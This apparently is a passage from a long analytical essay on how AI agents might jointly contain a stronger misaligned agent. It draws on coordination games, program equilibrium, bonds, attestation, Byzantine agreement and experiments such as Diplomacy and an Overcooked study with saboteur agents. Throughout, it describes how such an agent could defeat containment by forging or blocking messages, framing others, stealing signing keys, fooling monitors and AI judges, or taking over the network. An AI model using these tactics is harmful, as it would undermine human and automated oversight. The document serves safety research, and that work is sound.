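| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 8 rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Until a die ended it (1 in 8 each round) | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |

Messages made joint resistance more common in every row, and rulers wronged people less often. But even with messages, most attempts to divide the subjects succeeded. The resistance rates somewhat understate what the subjects achieved, because rulers who met early resistance often stopped trying and were no longer counted. The rates also varied widely between sessions, from 0% to 89% in the 50-round groups with messages, as one would expect in a game with several equilibria.

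When the ruler wronged both subjects at once, the subjects resisted together 69% of the time, and rulers soon stopped doing this. The subjects could evidently coordinate when both had something to gain.

The favoured subject's message mattered most. When only the victim announced an intention to resist, both subjects resisted in 1% to 4% of cases. When both announced it, both resisted in 48% to 70%. Everyone expects a victim to want help, so the others learn little from the victim's message. If D attacks A, B's message is the one that could change what A and C do.

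Rulers punished subjects who helped. In nine of the 8-round games that the ruler went on to dominate, only the favoured subject resisted in the first round, and in eight of these the ruler targeted that subject next. Cason and Mui then reshuffled the subjects' labels every round in some groups, so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8% without any messages, a larger increase than messages produced in games of the same length.

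In the earlier experiment, Cason and Mui (2007, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*) let some rulers read the subjects' messages. The subjects wrote different messages when they knew a ruler could read them, and the rulers used what they read to choose their victims. In that one-round game, non-binding messages raised the share of rounds without any wrongdoing from 7% to between 25% and 37%.

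Some of this resistance came from people who disliked the ruler's conduct so much that they gave up money to stop it. The experiments may therefore overestimate resistance among agents loyal to separate principals, which may lack that motive, but not among agents that share a goal. The students' rulers also had only one weapon, and couldn't disable a subject or tamper with the messages.

### What changes when the agents are AI systems

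AI agents can exchange thousands of messages within minutes, so they can nearly eliminate accidental loss by sending an alert several times. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a million. Speed also makes perfect simultaneity less important. Halpern and Moses define a weaker kind of common knowledge, in which everyone learns a fact within a short interval, and show that a broadcast with a small spread in arrival times can produce it. If A, B and C attack within a tenth of a second of one another and D needs a minute to disable one of them, the delay hardly matters. But D may be just as fast, and faster communication doesn't make a promise more believable. For that, the agents would need costly signals or binding conditional promises.

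A public rule may help more than faster messages. Halpern and Moses mention that people can come to share common knowledge by witnessing something together or by belonging to a community whose members all know it, as drivers know what a red light means. Designers can build a public rule into every agent before it joins the network. For example, if the shared log shows an agent using another principal's password without permission, every agent cuts off its access at the start of the next minute. Because the rule already specifies what counts as a breach, who responds and when, the agents need only see the same log.

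Such a rule also changes an assumption behind the generals' problem. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals have no initial plans for attack. If they had agreed to attack at dawn unless told otherwise, they could do it without sending a message. But if one general then called off the attack and the message was lost, the other could attack alone. Automatic plans are therefore safest when the first step is easy to undo, such as suspending an account.

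The rule has to be precise. If it forbids "serious harm", each agent must judge D's conduct for itself and guess how the others have judged it, as in a global game. A precise rule avoids this but shows D exactly how far it can go. D could take a little from each agent, staying just inside the limit and never triggering a response. The rule also doesn't establish who was actually using the password.

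Copies of one model can predict each other without communicating, which generals can't do. If B and C always make the same choice, A needs to be only 67% sure that they will join, instead of the 82% it would need for each if they chose independently. If A is also a copy and has the same information, it can expect them to reach the same conclusion it does. Philosophers dispute whether this gives A a reason to join, since its choice doesn't cause theirs, but A doesn't need to resolve this if it has a record of how the model behaves. If copies have joined in 95% of similar cases, A can be about 90% sure that both will join, even if they decide independently.

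Copies of the same model can better predict what the others will do, but they may still not know what the others have seen. A copy that missed the alert won't act on it, however well A can predict its reasoning. Different instructions or principals may also lead copies to different decisions. Predictability can support inaction as well as action, because copies with a record of doing nothing will correctly expect one another to do nothing. D may be able to make the same predictions, especially if it is a modified copy of the same model and can test on itself which threats make the others hold back.

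The greatest difference from the laboratory may be that D can interfere with the messages. If D can read them, it can attack whoever offers to help, as the rulers did. Encryption protects the contents, but D may still learn a lot from which agents suddenly start talking to each other. Hiding which agent took part in a joint action could also help, as it did when Cason and Mui reshuffled the labels.

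If D can forge messages, it could tell A that B and C are ready, to lure A into attacking alone. This possibility also makes genuine messages less useful. Suppose A initially thinks there is an even chance that B and C are ready. If they are, A always receives a message saying so, and if they aren't, D forges one with probability *f*. After receiving the message, A should believe they are ready with probability 1/(1 + *f*), which reaches the necessary 2/3 only if *f* is at most 1/2. Digital signatures would make forgery much harder, unless D has stolen the keys along with the machines.

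Blocking messages takes less skill. In the broadcast example, each recipient will join only if it thinks the others are at least 82% likely to have received the alert. If D can stop more than about 18% of the alerts, and the agents know it, even those that receive one will stay out. Sending more copies doesn't help if D controls the channel, because they all fail together. The agents could send each other a signal every second and treat silence as a warning, so cutting the line would alert them. But ordinary faults also cause silence, and if the agents attacked whenever a cable failed, D could start a fight among them by unplugging one.

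## Commitments that other agents can check

Even if a promise arrives intact and on time, other agents may not be able to rely on it, because the agent that made it may do better by breaking it. Threats have the same weakness, especially when the target is stronger than the agent making them.

Suppose A, B and C announce that they will attack D together if it robs any of them. If their strengths add, they have a 12/22 chance of winning. As in the game with retaliation, each gains 3 if the attack succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. Once D has robbed A, each of the three would lose about 1.1 on average by attacking, so they do better to let the theft go. D can work this out beforehand and ignore the announcement. But if the three had no choice except to attack, and D stood to lose enough, D would leave A alone and nobody would have to fight.

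A commitment is *credible* if others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out, either because it will still want to when the time comes or because it can't do otherwise. A *conditional commitment* binds an agent to act if, and only if, specified others also act. For example, a shop might promise to match any competitor's price.

Conditional commitments can also contradict each other or leave the outcome open. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two agents each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both join or both stay out. The paper avoids these problems by making each commitment depend on the *text* of the other commitment instead of the action that results from it.

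### Programs that read one another

Computer programs suit this approach because one program can read another's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program to act for it, and every program can read the others before it acts. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could gain by submitting a different program.

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes in episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), each of two players can either add 1 to its own payoff or add 3 to the other's. Each does better by taking the 1, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. If both instead submit a program to play for them that gives the 3 when the two programs are identical and takes the 1 otherwise, both get 3. A player that submits anything else gets at most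 1, so neither has a reason to change.

A, B and C could each submit a similar program:

```
IF the programs of A, B and C are identical
THEN join the attack on D
ELSE stay out
```

Suppose A, B and C are sure to win if all three join. The table shows what happens when A and B submit this program and C chooses among three programs.

| C's program | A and B | C | Payoffs to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
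| The same program | Join | Joins | 3, 3, 3 |
| "Stay out" | Stay out | Stays out | 0, 0, 0 |
| "Join, whatever the others do" | Stay out | Joins alone | 0, 0, −6 |

Each of A, B and C does best by submitting the same program as the other two, so the three programs are an equilibrium. In the assurance game, A had to be about 82% sure that each ally would join before it joined, but here it doesn't have to estimate those chances, because its program joins only when the other two will.

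A condition can also stop free-riding. In the earlier example where each participant has a 10% chance of failing, the fourth agent, E, had an expected payoff of 2.92 from staying out and 2.79 from joining. Suppose A, B and C submit a program that joins only if all four programs are identical. If E refuses to submit it too, the coalition doesn't form and E gets nothing, so E submits it and expects 2.79. The expected payoff of each of the other three rises from 1.92 to 2.79. But D can now stop the whole coalition by bribing or disabling E alone, even though A, B and C might have won without E.

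Tennenholtz also gives a version for any number of players. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player's payoff as low as they can. With these programs, an equilibrium can produce any result that the players' strategies can achieve, provided each player gets at least as much as it could get while the others were holding its payoff down in this way.

### Cooperation without identical code

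Exact matching is fragile. Oesterheld notes that an extra space in one program would break it, as would rewriting the rule in the equivalent form "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adds that two such programs would defect against each other if one were in C++ and the other in Python. Different companies would presumably build A, B and C, so the three would have to agree on every character in advance. The result can be perverse, as in the last row of the table, where the most willing ally has to fight alone.

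Checking an opponent's code for a looser resemblance isn't safe either. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In the coalition of A, B and C, each agent's program would join if it found a proof that the other two programs would join.

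Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that all three join, even though this seems circular and one might expect their searches to fail. Let *J* be the statement "A, B and C all join".

1. If *J* has a proof, then there is also a proof that B and C join, so A's program finds one and joins. The same goes for B's and C's programs. So if *J* has a proof, *J* is true.
2. The logical system that the programs use can itself prove step 1.
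3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if *J* has a proof, then *J* is true", it can prove *J*.
4. So *J* has a proof, the programs find it, and all three join.

The original argument covers two programs, but it works the same way for three. The programs don't need to share a language or even use exactly the same logical system. As long as A's logical system proves only true statements, A's program never joins when B's or C's won't. Programs that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

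FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 4 by taking the 1 and receiving the other program's 3. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw and designed a second program, PrudentBot, that exploits such opponents. A coalition against D should keep FairBot's behavior, because A and B need an ally that always joins.

The main difficulty with proofs is that nobody may be able to prove much about what a large neural network will do. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of trying to prove what it will do. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating,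 and every program above it copies that choice. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 nested simulations on average.

With three players, this method fails. A's program has to simulate both B's and C's, and each of those has to simulate two more. If ε is 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 others on average, which makes more than 600 at the tenth level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help. A might see B refuse to cooperate without learning whether B is at fault or is only punishing C.

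Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. A program acts immediately if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it simulates the other programs with the start of the sequence removed, so that all the simulations stop at the same number. These programs can reach almost any result that Tennenholtz's exact matching can. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, no program of this kind can reach all of these results.

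This robustness slightly lowers A's and B's payoffs if C never joins, because their programs still attack without C whenever the first number is below ε. Each loses 6 in a failed attack, for an average loss of 0.3 if ε is 5% and 0.06 if it is 1%.

### How much conditional commitments could achieve

Kalai and colleagues prove the *commitment folk theorem*. For any two-player game with finitely many strategies, there is a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria produce every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could get if the other tried to minimize its payoff. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without one. The result extends to more players if the players punishing a deviator can coordinate.

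The theorem covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because it lets the players choose an outcome by lottery. In one game that Kalai and colleagues analyse, a lottery gives each player 5 on average, while the best equal outcome from Tennenholtz's programs gives each about 3.1. The players don't need a trusted person to run the lottery. Each secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, they add the numbers, and the part after the decimal point decides the outcome. A player that picks at random makes every value of that part equally likely, whatever the others pick.

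Such a lottery could solve the earlier problem in which three of the four agents A, B, C and E had to fight D, and each wanted to be the one that stayed out. Each could commit to a lottery that picks who stays out, on condition that the others commit too. If the three fighters are sure to win, each of the four agents has an expected payoff of 3.25.

The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't predict what will happen. Always letting E stay out is also an equilibrium. So is an agreement that gives D nearly everything, as long as the others get slightly more than they could secure by refusing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players would have to coordinate on one of the many equilibria, and suggest that ordinary talk could help.

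The players in the theorem also know everything relevant about each other. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider players with secrets. In their example, one country offers another a share of some territory. The second country may be strong or weak. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it offers too little to satisfy a strong country, which would reject the offer and fight. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack.

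Di Giovanni and Clifton let each player commit to reveal its secrets only to players that have made a matching commitment. The second country can then admit the inspectors once the first is bound to a fair division and can't exploit what the inspectors find. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, any efficient result can be an equilibrium if each player prefers it to being punished. A might have a similar problem with B and C, which may want to inspect A's systems before relying on A but could later use what they learn to expel it.

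The proof assumes that players can hide information but can't falsify it. It also assumes that they can see one another's commitments, and Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that AI systems did not yet have such abilities.

### Contracts and broken promises in Diplomacy

When agents can't read each other's programs, they can still punish those that break agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* using the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight for control of a map of Europe. Players can negotiate before each turn, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. They then all move at once. One player's army can support another's, so allies can take places that neither could take alone.

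The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, started with agents that could play well but not communicate. They added two ways for pairs of agents to make contracts for the next turn. In one, the pair could agree not to attack each other. In the other, they could agree on exactly which moves both would make. An agent chose a contract by simulating how the game might continue under different ones and looking for one that benefited both sides.

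When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated of these *deviators* assumed its partner would keep the contract and looked for the most profitable response, which was often to break it.

Two kinds of agent tried to defend themselves. One stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract with it. The other, the *sanctioning* agent, spent the rest of the game trying to raise its own chance of winning and lower the deviator's, giving the two aims equal weight. The table shows how much agents gained by deviating.

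| Deviator | Opponents | How often the deviator won, compared with each opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks contracts whenever it seems profitable | Agents that keep contracts and never retaliate | Two to three times as often |
| Breaks contracts whenever it seems profitable | A majority of sanctioning agents | Much less often |
| Has learned when to break contracts | Six sanctioning agents | 1.0% to 1.7% more often |

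The last deviator kept its contracts until the gain from breaking one was high enough and the others' ability to retaliate was low enough. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds over many thousands of games, and the resulting agent kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. Games in which it broke a no-attack contract lasted 101 turns on average, with the break on turn 82, and it won 53% of them.

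This is good evidence that punishment can keep agents honest when they are about equally strong, but it is less reassuring about D. The tuned deviator broke its contracts when the others were too weak to punish it, and the agents facing D may be too weak from the start. The contracts also involved only two agents and one turn, so the experiment did not test whether three agents would hold together against a fourth. However, alliances may be harder to maintain in Diplomacy than in containment, because the players are competing to win the whole game.

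Sanctioning wasn't fully stable either. It becomes a heavy burden when many agents break contracts, which tempts agents to leave the punishing to others (second-order free-riding). *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that agents may also need reputations or repeated games with the same opponents.

Later research has focused on letting agents read commitments before they act. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, so it doesn't need formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play against each other and read their opponents' programs. Some of the programs were cooperative and others were deceptive. A language model's reading of B's program is much weaker assurance than a proof,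 because B, or D posing as B, may have written the program to mislead the model.

Agents may also see only part of each other's programs, or know only which company made them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a set of probabilities for what its opponent's program might be. In the paper's experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful programs spread. Partial inspection could therefore help A, B and C, although Duclaux and colleagues study it mainly as a way for AI agents to collude. They also used the proof checker Lean to verify results about proof-searching programs.

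### How to make a commitment checkable

All these programs work only if the program A shows the others is the one that controls A's actions. *Remote attestation* can provide some evidence of this. A secure chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. B can compare this fingerprint with that of the program A published.

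B learns from a match which software A's machine loaded, but not how that software will behave. If the software is a large neural network, B may learn little from knowing which one it is. It might be better to put the commitment in a small separate program that the network can't override. For example, A's program could cut off D's access to A's systems as soon as B's and C's programs are ready to do the same. A program that short might be simple enough to prove how it will behave. Attestation still wouldn't rule out that A's principal has a second agent elsewhere that restores D's access, and D may be skilled enough to break into the chip.

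Money can make a commitment credible without anyone reading a program. Suppose A, B and C each deposit a bond with a third party, and each forfeits it by staying out while the other two attack. In the example at the start of this section, an attack was worth −1.1 to each, so any bond above 1.1 makes attacking the better choice. Forfeiture must depend on what the others do, because an agent that lost its bond whenever it stayed out might have to choose between losing the bond and attacking alone.

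The other agents could also require D to deposit a bond before it joined the network, which could remove much of its advantage. Punishing D by force is dangerous because D is strong, but a third party that already holds D's money can punish it without a fight. If D could gain 10 from a theft and had a 50% chance of getting caught, a bond of more than 20 would deter it. Like other penalties, a bond would not deter D from trying to take over the whole network, including the systems that held the bond.

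*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes markets for AI agents that combine several such measures. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner, and a tamper-resistant log would record what agents did and why. Agents would deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, and would forfeit it to the injured party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. *Smart contracts*, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would release payment only after checking that an agent had done its task within the agreed limits. An AI judge would decide whether the agent had succeeded when the work was too complicated for a simple program to assess.

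The main attraction for A, B and C is that such a market could punish D for them, by freezing its deposits and revoking its identity, without any of them risking retaliation. But this would leave much of the work to the judges and overseers, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate the AI judges. A very capable system might also overwhelm or mislead the people who check important decisions. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so the market would have to reward owners for accepting them. The market would also have to stay largely separate from the open internet, which would limit its usefulness. The proposal is a design whose parts have been tested more than the whole.

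Tomašev and colleagues' proposal also conflicts in part with program equilibrium. They would hide the details of the market's monitoring from agents to stop them gaming it, but program equilibrium depends on agents seeing how others will respond. A market could reconcile the two by publishing the penalties and keeping the detection methods secret.

### How commitments can backfire

D can read A's published program as well as B can, and it can run copies in private until it finds an input that makes the program stay out of the coalition. This is easier when the programs wait for one another, because D can stop all three by making C's look unreliable. A could show its program only to the other members, but D would still get it if it took over any of them. Publishing only the small program that holds the commitment would avoid exposing the rest of A's code.

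Agents with a binding commitment must carry it out even when they have been given false information. Suppose D plants evidence that C has broken into A's systems. If A and B must shut out any intruder, they will shut out C and face D with a combined strength of 7 against its 10. Their principals would therefore want a way to call off an action. But if A's principal can release A from its commitment, D can go back to bribing or threatening that principal. The principals could require two of the three to agree before releasing any agent, so that D would have to bribe or threaten two of them, but this would also make real mistakes slower to correct.

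D can make commitments too. Suppose it binds itself to destroy any agent that joins a coalition, even if doing so leaves D worse off. This threat works on agents that take it into account, so A, B and C would do better to bind themselves first to ignore threats, and D would do better to act before they do. This creates a *commitment race*, in which each side hurries to commit so that the other has to give way. If both commit before either sees what the other has done, the coalition attacks and D carries out its threat, which may be the worst result for everyone.

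The online post *Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision conditional on the others' decisions. The post claims only that this would prevent some of these races. D would have little reason to accept the delay unless the network refused to recognise commitments made without it.

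The designers of A, B and C can build in the commitment before D joins the network. D then gains nothing by making a threat, because a threat can't change what the three will do. But D takes over other agents' machines, and the commitment works only as long as D can't rewrite the three agents' programs.

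## Detecting the defector and avoiding false accusations

A commitment to shut out any intruder is useful only if the agents can identify the intruder. So far A, B and C have known that it is D. In practice they would have to work out whether anyone had broken the rules, who had done it, and which members of the coalition they could still trust.

An agent can know that a defection occurred without knowing who did it or whom it can trust to help. Suppose B's log shows that someone used C's password to copy the customer records of B's principal. Unless the log is faulty, B knows about the breach, but it doesn't know who was responsible, because someone may have stolen the password. B could ask A for help, but D may already control the machine that A runs on.

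### What one alarm is worth

Suppose 1 agent in 100 is misaligned, and a test catches 95% of misaligned agents but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 agents, the test flags 95 of the 100 misaligned agents and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 16% of flagged agents (95 of 590) are misaligned. Although the test is fairly accurate, most of the agents it flags are harmless because harmless agents are so much more common.

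A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Evidence against an agent | Chance that it is misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One test flags it | 16% |
| Two tests flag it, but the second just repeats the first | 16% |
| Two tests flag it, and the second repeats the first half of the time | 26% |
| Two independent tests flag it | 78% |
| Three independent tests flag it | 99% |

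Two copies of one model may be fooled by the same things, so a second copy's agreement may add little or nothing. A tester might also cover for another copy of itself (see the next section). Requiring two independent flags also lets more defectors through, since both tests catch only 90% of them.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that misalignment arising from a situation, rather than from training, might be dangerously correlated across instances of a model. A misalignment rate of 1 in 100 could then mean that one agent in 100 is misaligned, or that there is a 1 in 100 chance that all the copies are. A coalition can survive the first case much more easily than the second.

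How sure the agents must be before expelling an ally depends on how much they would lose from each kind of mistake. In the earlier example of fear between allies, an agent that expected to lose ten times as much by keeping a misaligned ally as by expelling a harmless one favored expulsion once its suspicion reached just over 9%. A single flag is enough to reach that level, although 84% of the agents expelled after one flag would be innocent. If the two losses were equal, the suspicion would have to exceed 50%, and the agent should wait for a second test. A coalition that needs all three of its members is closer to the equal-loss case, because expelling a harmless C would end it.

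Knowing that a breach has occurred makes the test more informative. If the agents are sure that exactly one of four committed the breach and have no other clues, each of the four has a 25% chance of being guilty before any test. A flagged agent is then guilty about 86% of the time.

A defector as capable as D could weaken all this evidence. If D's skill cuts its chance of being caught from 95% to 20%, a flagged agent is misaligned only about 4% of the time. If the chance falls below 5%, D is less likely to be flagged than a harmless agent, so a flag becomes slight evidence that an agent is harmless. D could also frame others. If the test still caught 95% of defectors but D framed one harmless agent in ten, a flagged agent would be misaligned about 6% of the time. Even if D frames no one, the possibility of framing lets it claim that true evidence against it was planted.

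### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Game theorists have studied whether the threat of future punishment can keep players honest when they see one another's actions only through noisy signals. The answer depends a lot on whether everyone sees the same signal.

In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) analysed repeated games in which all players see the same public signal. They found conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. The central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must produce a different pattern of signals from a deviation by the other, so that the signals help identify who deviated.

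Suppose A and B share a server and see only its total load. Overuse by either agent raises the load by the same amount, so the load doesn't show which one is responsible. The only way to deter overuse is to punish both whenever the load is high, but that would also punish them for an innocent surge in demand. If A's overuse tended to show up at night and B's during the day, the agents could make the more likely culprit compensate the other. A mistake would then be unfair to one agent, but the group as a whole would lose nothing because the compensation would stay within it.

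*Private* signals, which differ from one agent to another, cause a deeper problem. Suppose each agent has only its own alarm, and all of them keep the rules and expect the others to do the same. If A's alarm goes off, A should conclude that it is false. B and C, whose alarms stayed silent, would see any punishment as an unprovoked attack, so A does better to do nothing. But if nobody acts on alarms, nothing deters cheating, and the good behaviour that led A to dismiss its alarm won't last. The agents also lack common knowledge of a breach, so even those who detect one can't count on the others to help punish it.

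Communication can solve much of this. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, used the example of firms that secretly cut prices. A firm can't see its rivals' prices, but it can infer something about them from its own sales. They constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and proved that these equilibria can support a wide range of cooperative outcomes.

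However, the players must have a reason to report truthfully, and giving them one can itself reduce their payoffs. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, showed that players can deter cheating with smaller losses by delaying their reports, and obtained a general result for three or more players. One advantage of waiting is that it reduces false punishments. Suppose an alarm goes off wrongly in 5% of periods and correctly in 50% of periods in which an agent cheats. If the others punish after a single alarm, they will punish an innocent agent at least once in ten periods 40% of the time. If they wait for ten periods and punish only after three or more alarms, the figure is about 1%, and they still catch a persistent cheat 95% of the time. Waiting works against a long series of small offences, but it may not help if D needs only one large offence.

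Sugaya (2011) proved that patient players can generally sustain cooperation on private signals even without communicating, if each player has enough possible signals. This shows that suitable strategies exist, but agents would still have to find them and expect one another to use them, which is presumably harder than communicating.

If B reports that C attacked it, A can't tell whether B is lying. One remedy is to punish both, so that neither lying nor attacking brings a gain. That may work when the two are equally strong, but a strong agent can bear a penalty that would cripple a weak one. A stronger agent, D, could falsely accuse C, accept the penalty, and still gain an advantage over C.

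### Punishing people for what they did not do

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) tested how false records affect punishment among people. Ambrus and Greiner put 339 students into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every student had 20 points and could either keep them all or contribute them all, which gave each of the three members 10 points. Each member earned 20 points if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did. In half of the treatments, the public record of contributions was always right. In the others, each contribution had a 10% chance of being recorded as no contribution, and everyone knew this.

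Some groups could not punish. In others, a student could give up 1 point to take 3 from another member, or 6 when the punishment was stronger. The table gives the averages per round.

| Record | Punishment | Contribution | Earnings after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.6 | 22.8 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| Sometimes wrong | None | 4.0 | 22.0 |
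| Sometimes wrong | Regular | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Sometimes wrong | Strong | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When records were accurate, students earned more the more severely they could punish. When records contained errors, regular punishment raised contributions but left students with less than they would have earned by keeping everything. Strong punishment only brought earnings back to roughly what they were without punishment. The loss from regular punishment is clear in Ambrus and Greiner's regressions but not in a simpler comparison of group averages, so its exact size is uncertain.

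With a 10% error rate, at least one member gets a false record in 27% of the rounds in which all three contribute. Students who were punished after contributing became less likely to contribute in the next round. This was true even when their record was wrong, though the effect was weaker, perhaps because they could see why the others had punished them.

These results probably depend on the details of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 combinations of 14 game features with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

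Voting may reduce the damage. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, gave groups of five the same kind of faulty record and compared three ways to punish. A member earned 50 points if nobody contributed and 75 if everyone did. Average earnings were 51 points when each member punished separately, 46 when one randomly chosen member decided for everyone, and 58 when punishment required votes from at least three of the other four members. Voting mainly stopped people from punishing contributors, since a member who wanted revenge almost never won majority support. Punishment by vote also didn't discourage contributors from contributing again, whereas punishment by individuals did.

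A vote is a natural safeguard for A, B and C against an ally that has misread its alarm or holds a grudge. But the students shared a record that contained errors but that nobody could manipulate, and each student judged it independently. A vote offers much less protection if D has altered the record, or if three of the voters are copies that misread it in the same way.

### Traitors who tell different stories

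Voting requires the agents to agree on what each of them has said, which a traitor can prevent by telling them different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses this difficulty to model computer systems with faulty parts. Unlike the coordinated attack problem, in which loyal generals depend on unreliable messengers, it assumes that the messengers are reliable and some of the generals are traitors.

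A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can then compare what they heard. In a solution, all loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what the commander ordered.

Three generals can't manage this if one may be a traitor. Teaching notes from Imperial College London give the argument. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the second lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

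- The second lieutenant is lying, and the commander is loyal. The first lieutenant must then attack.
- The commander is the traitor and sent different orders. The two lieutenants must then do the same thing, whatever it is.

The first lieutenant can't tell these cases apart, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the "retreat" order it received. So if the commander is the traitor, the first lieutenant attacks and the second retreats.

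A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two which order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still each have two copies of the commander's true order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders and so reach the same decision. In general, agreement with *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals, so two traitors require at least seven generals and three require at least ten.

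A, B, C and D therefore meet the minimum of four agents needed to tolerate one traitor. If D takes over C, there are two traitors, and A and B would need three more loyal agents. Leaving D out of the discussion doesn't help if D has secretly turned one of the others, because the remaining three agents would include a traitor and be one too few to tolerate it. D could also increase the number of traitors by registering copies of itself as separate agents, unless the network ties each identity to a real owner.

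Lamport and colleagues proved that unforgeable signatures remove this limit, so loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. A lying lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because it can't sign for the commander. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the signatures prove that it is the traitor, and the lieutenants can follow a rule agreed beforehand, such as retreating. This is a strong reason to give agents signing keys, but if D steals C's key, it can sign contradictory messages as C and make C look like the traitor.

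The loyal agents can also agree on a false accusation. If B signs a statement that C attacked it, the protocol ensures that they all receive the same statement and respond in the same way, even if the statement is false.

### A bad teammate in a simulated kitchen

Language-model agents have to make these judgements from messy evidence while doing other work. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested teams of four in a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. The agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, had three minutes to prepare as many soups as they could, and could chat while they worked. In most runs, one of them had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways:

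- The *Reneger* promised to do one thing and did another.
- The *Misallocator* did useful work, but took over its teammates' jobs.
- The *Disruptor* left ingredients in inconvenient places, which slowed down everyone after it.

With three kitchens, four conditions (including one with no bad teammate) and two sets of instructions about monitoring, the experiment had 720 runs.

The teams directed a complaint or correction at the culprit in 88% to 97% of runs, depending on the culprit's type. This is weaker evidence of detection than it sounds, because even a request to bring a tomato would count, and an agent could make one without suspecting anything. The teams both named the culprit and described what had gone wrong in only 61% of runs with a Reneger, 54% with a Misallocator and 31% with a Disruptor. Performance recovered clearly after detection only with the Reneger. Its broken promises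 were easy to check against the state of the kitchen, and teammates often responded by doing the job themselves. With the Disruptor, teammates tended to repeat the same order without working out the cause, which lay several steps earlier.

Heo and colleagues then told the agents to identify and confront whoever was causing each breakdown. The table shows the average number of soups.

| Bad teammate | Ordinary monitoring | Stronger monitoring |
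|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
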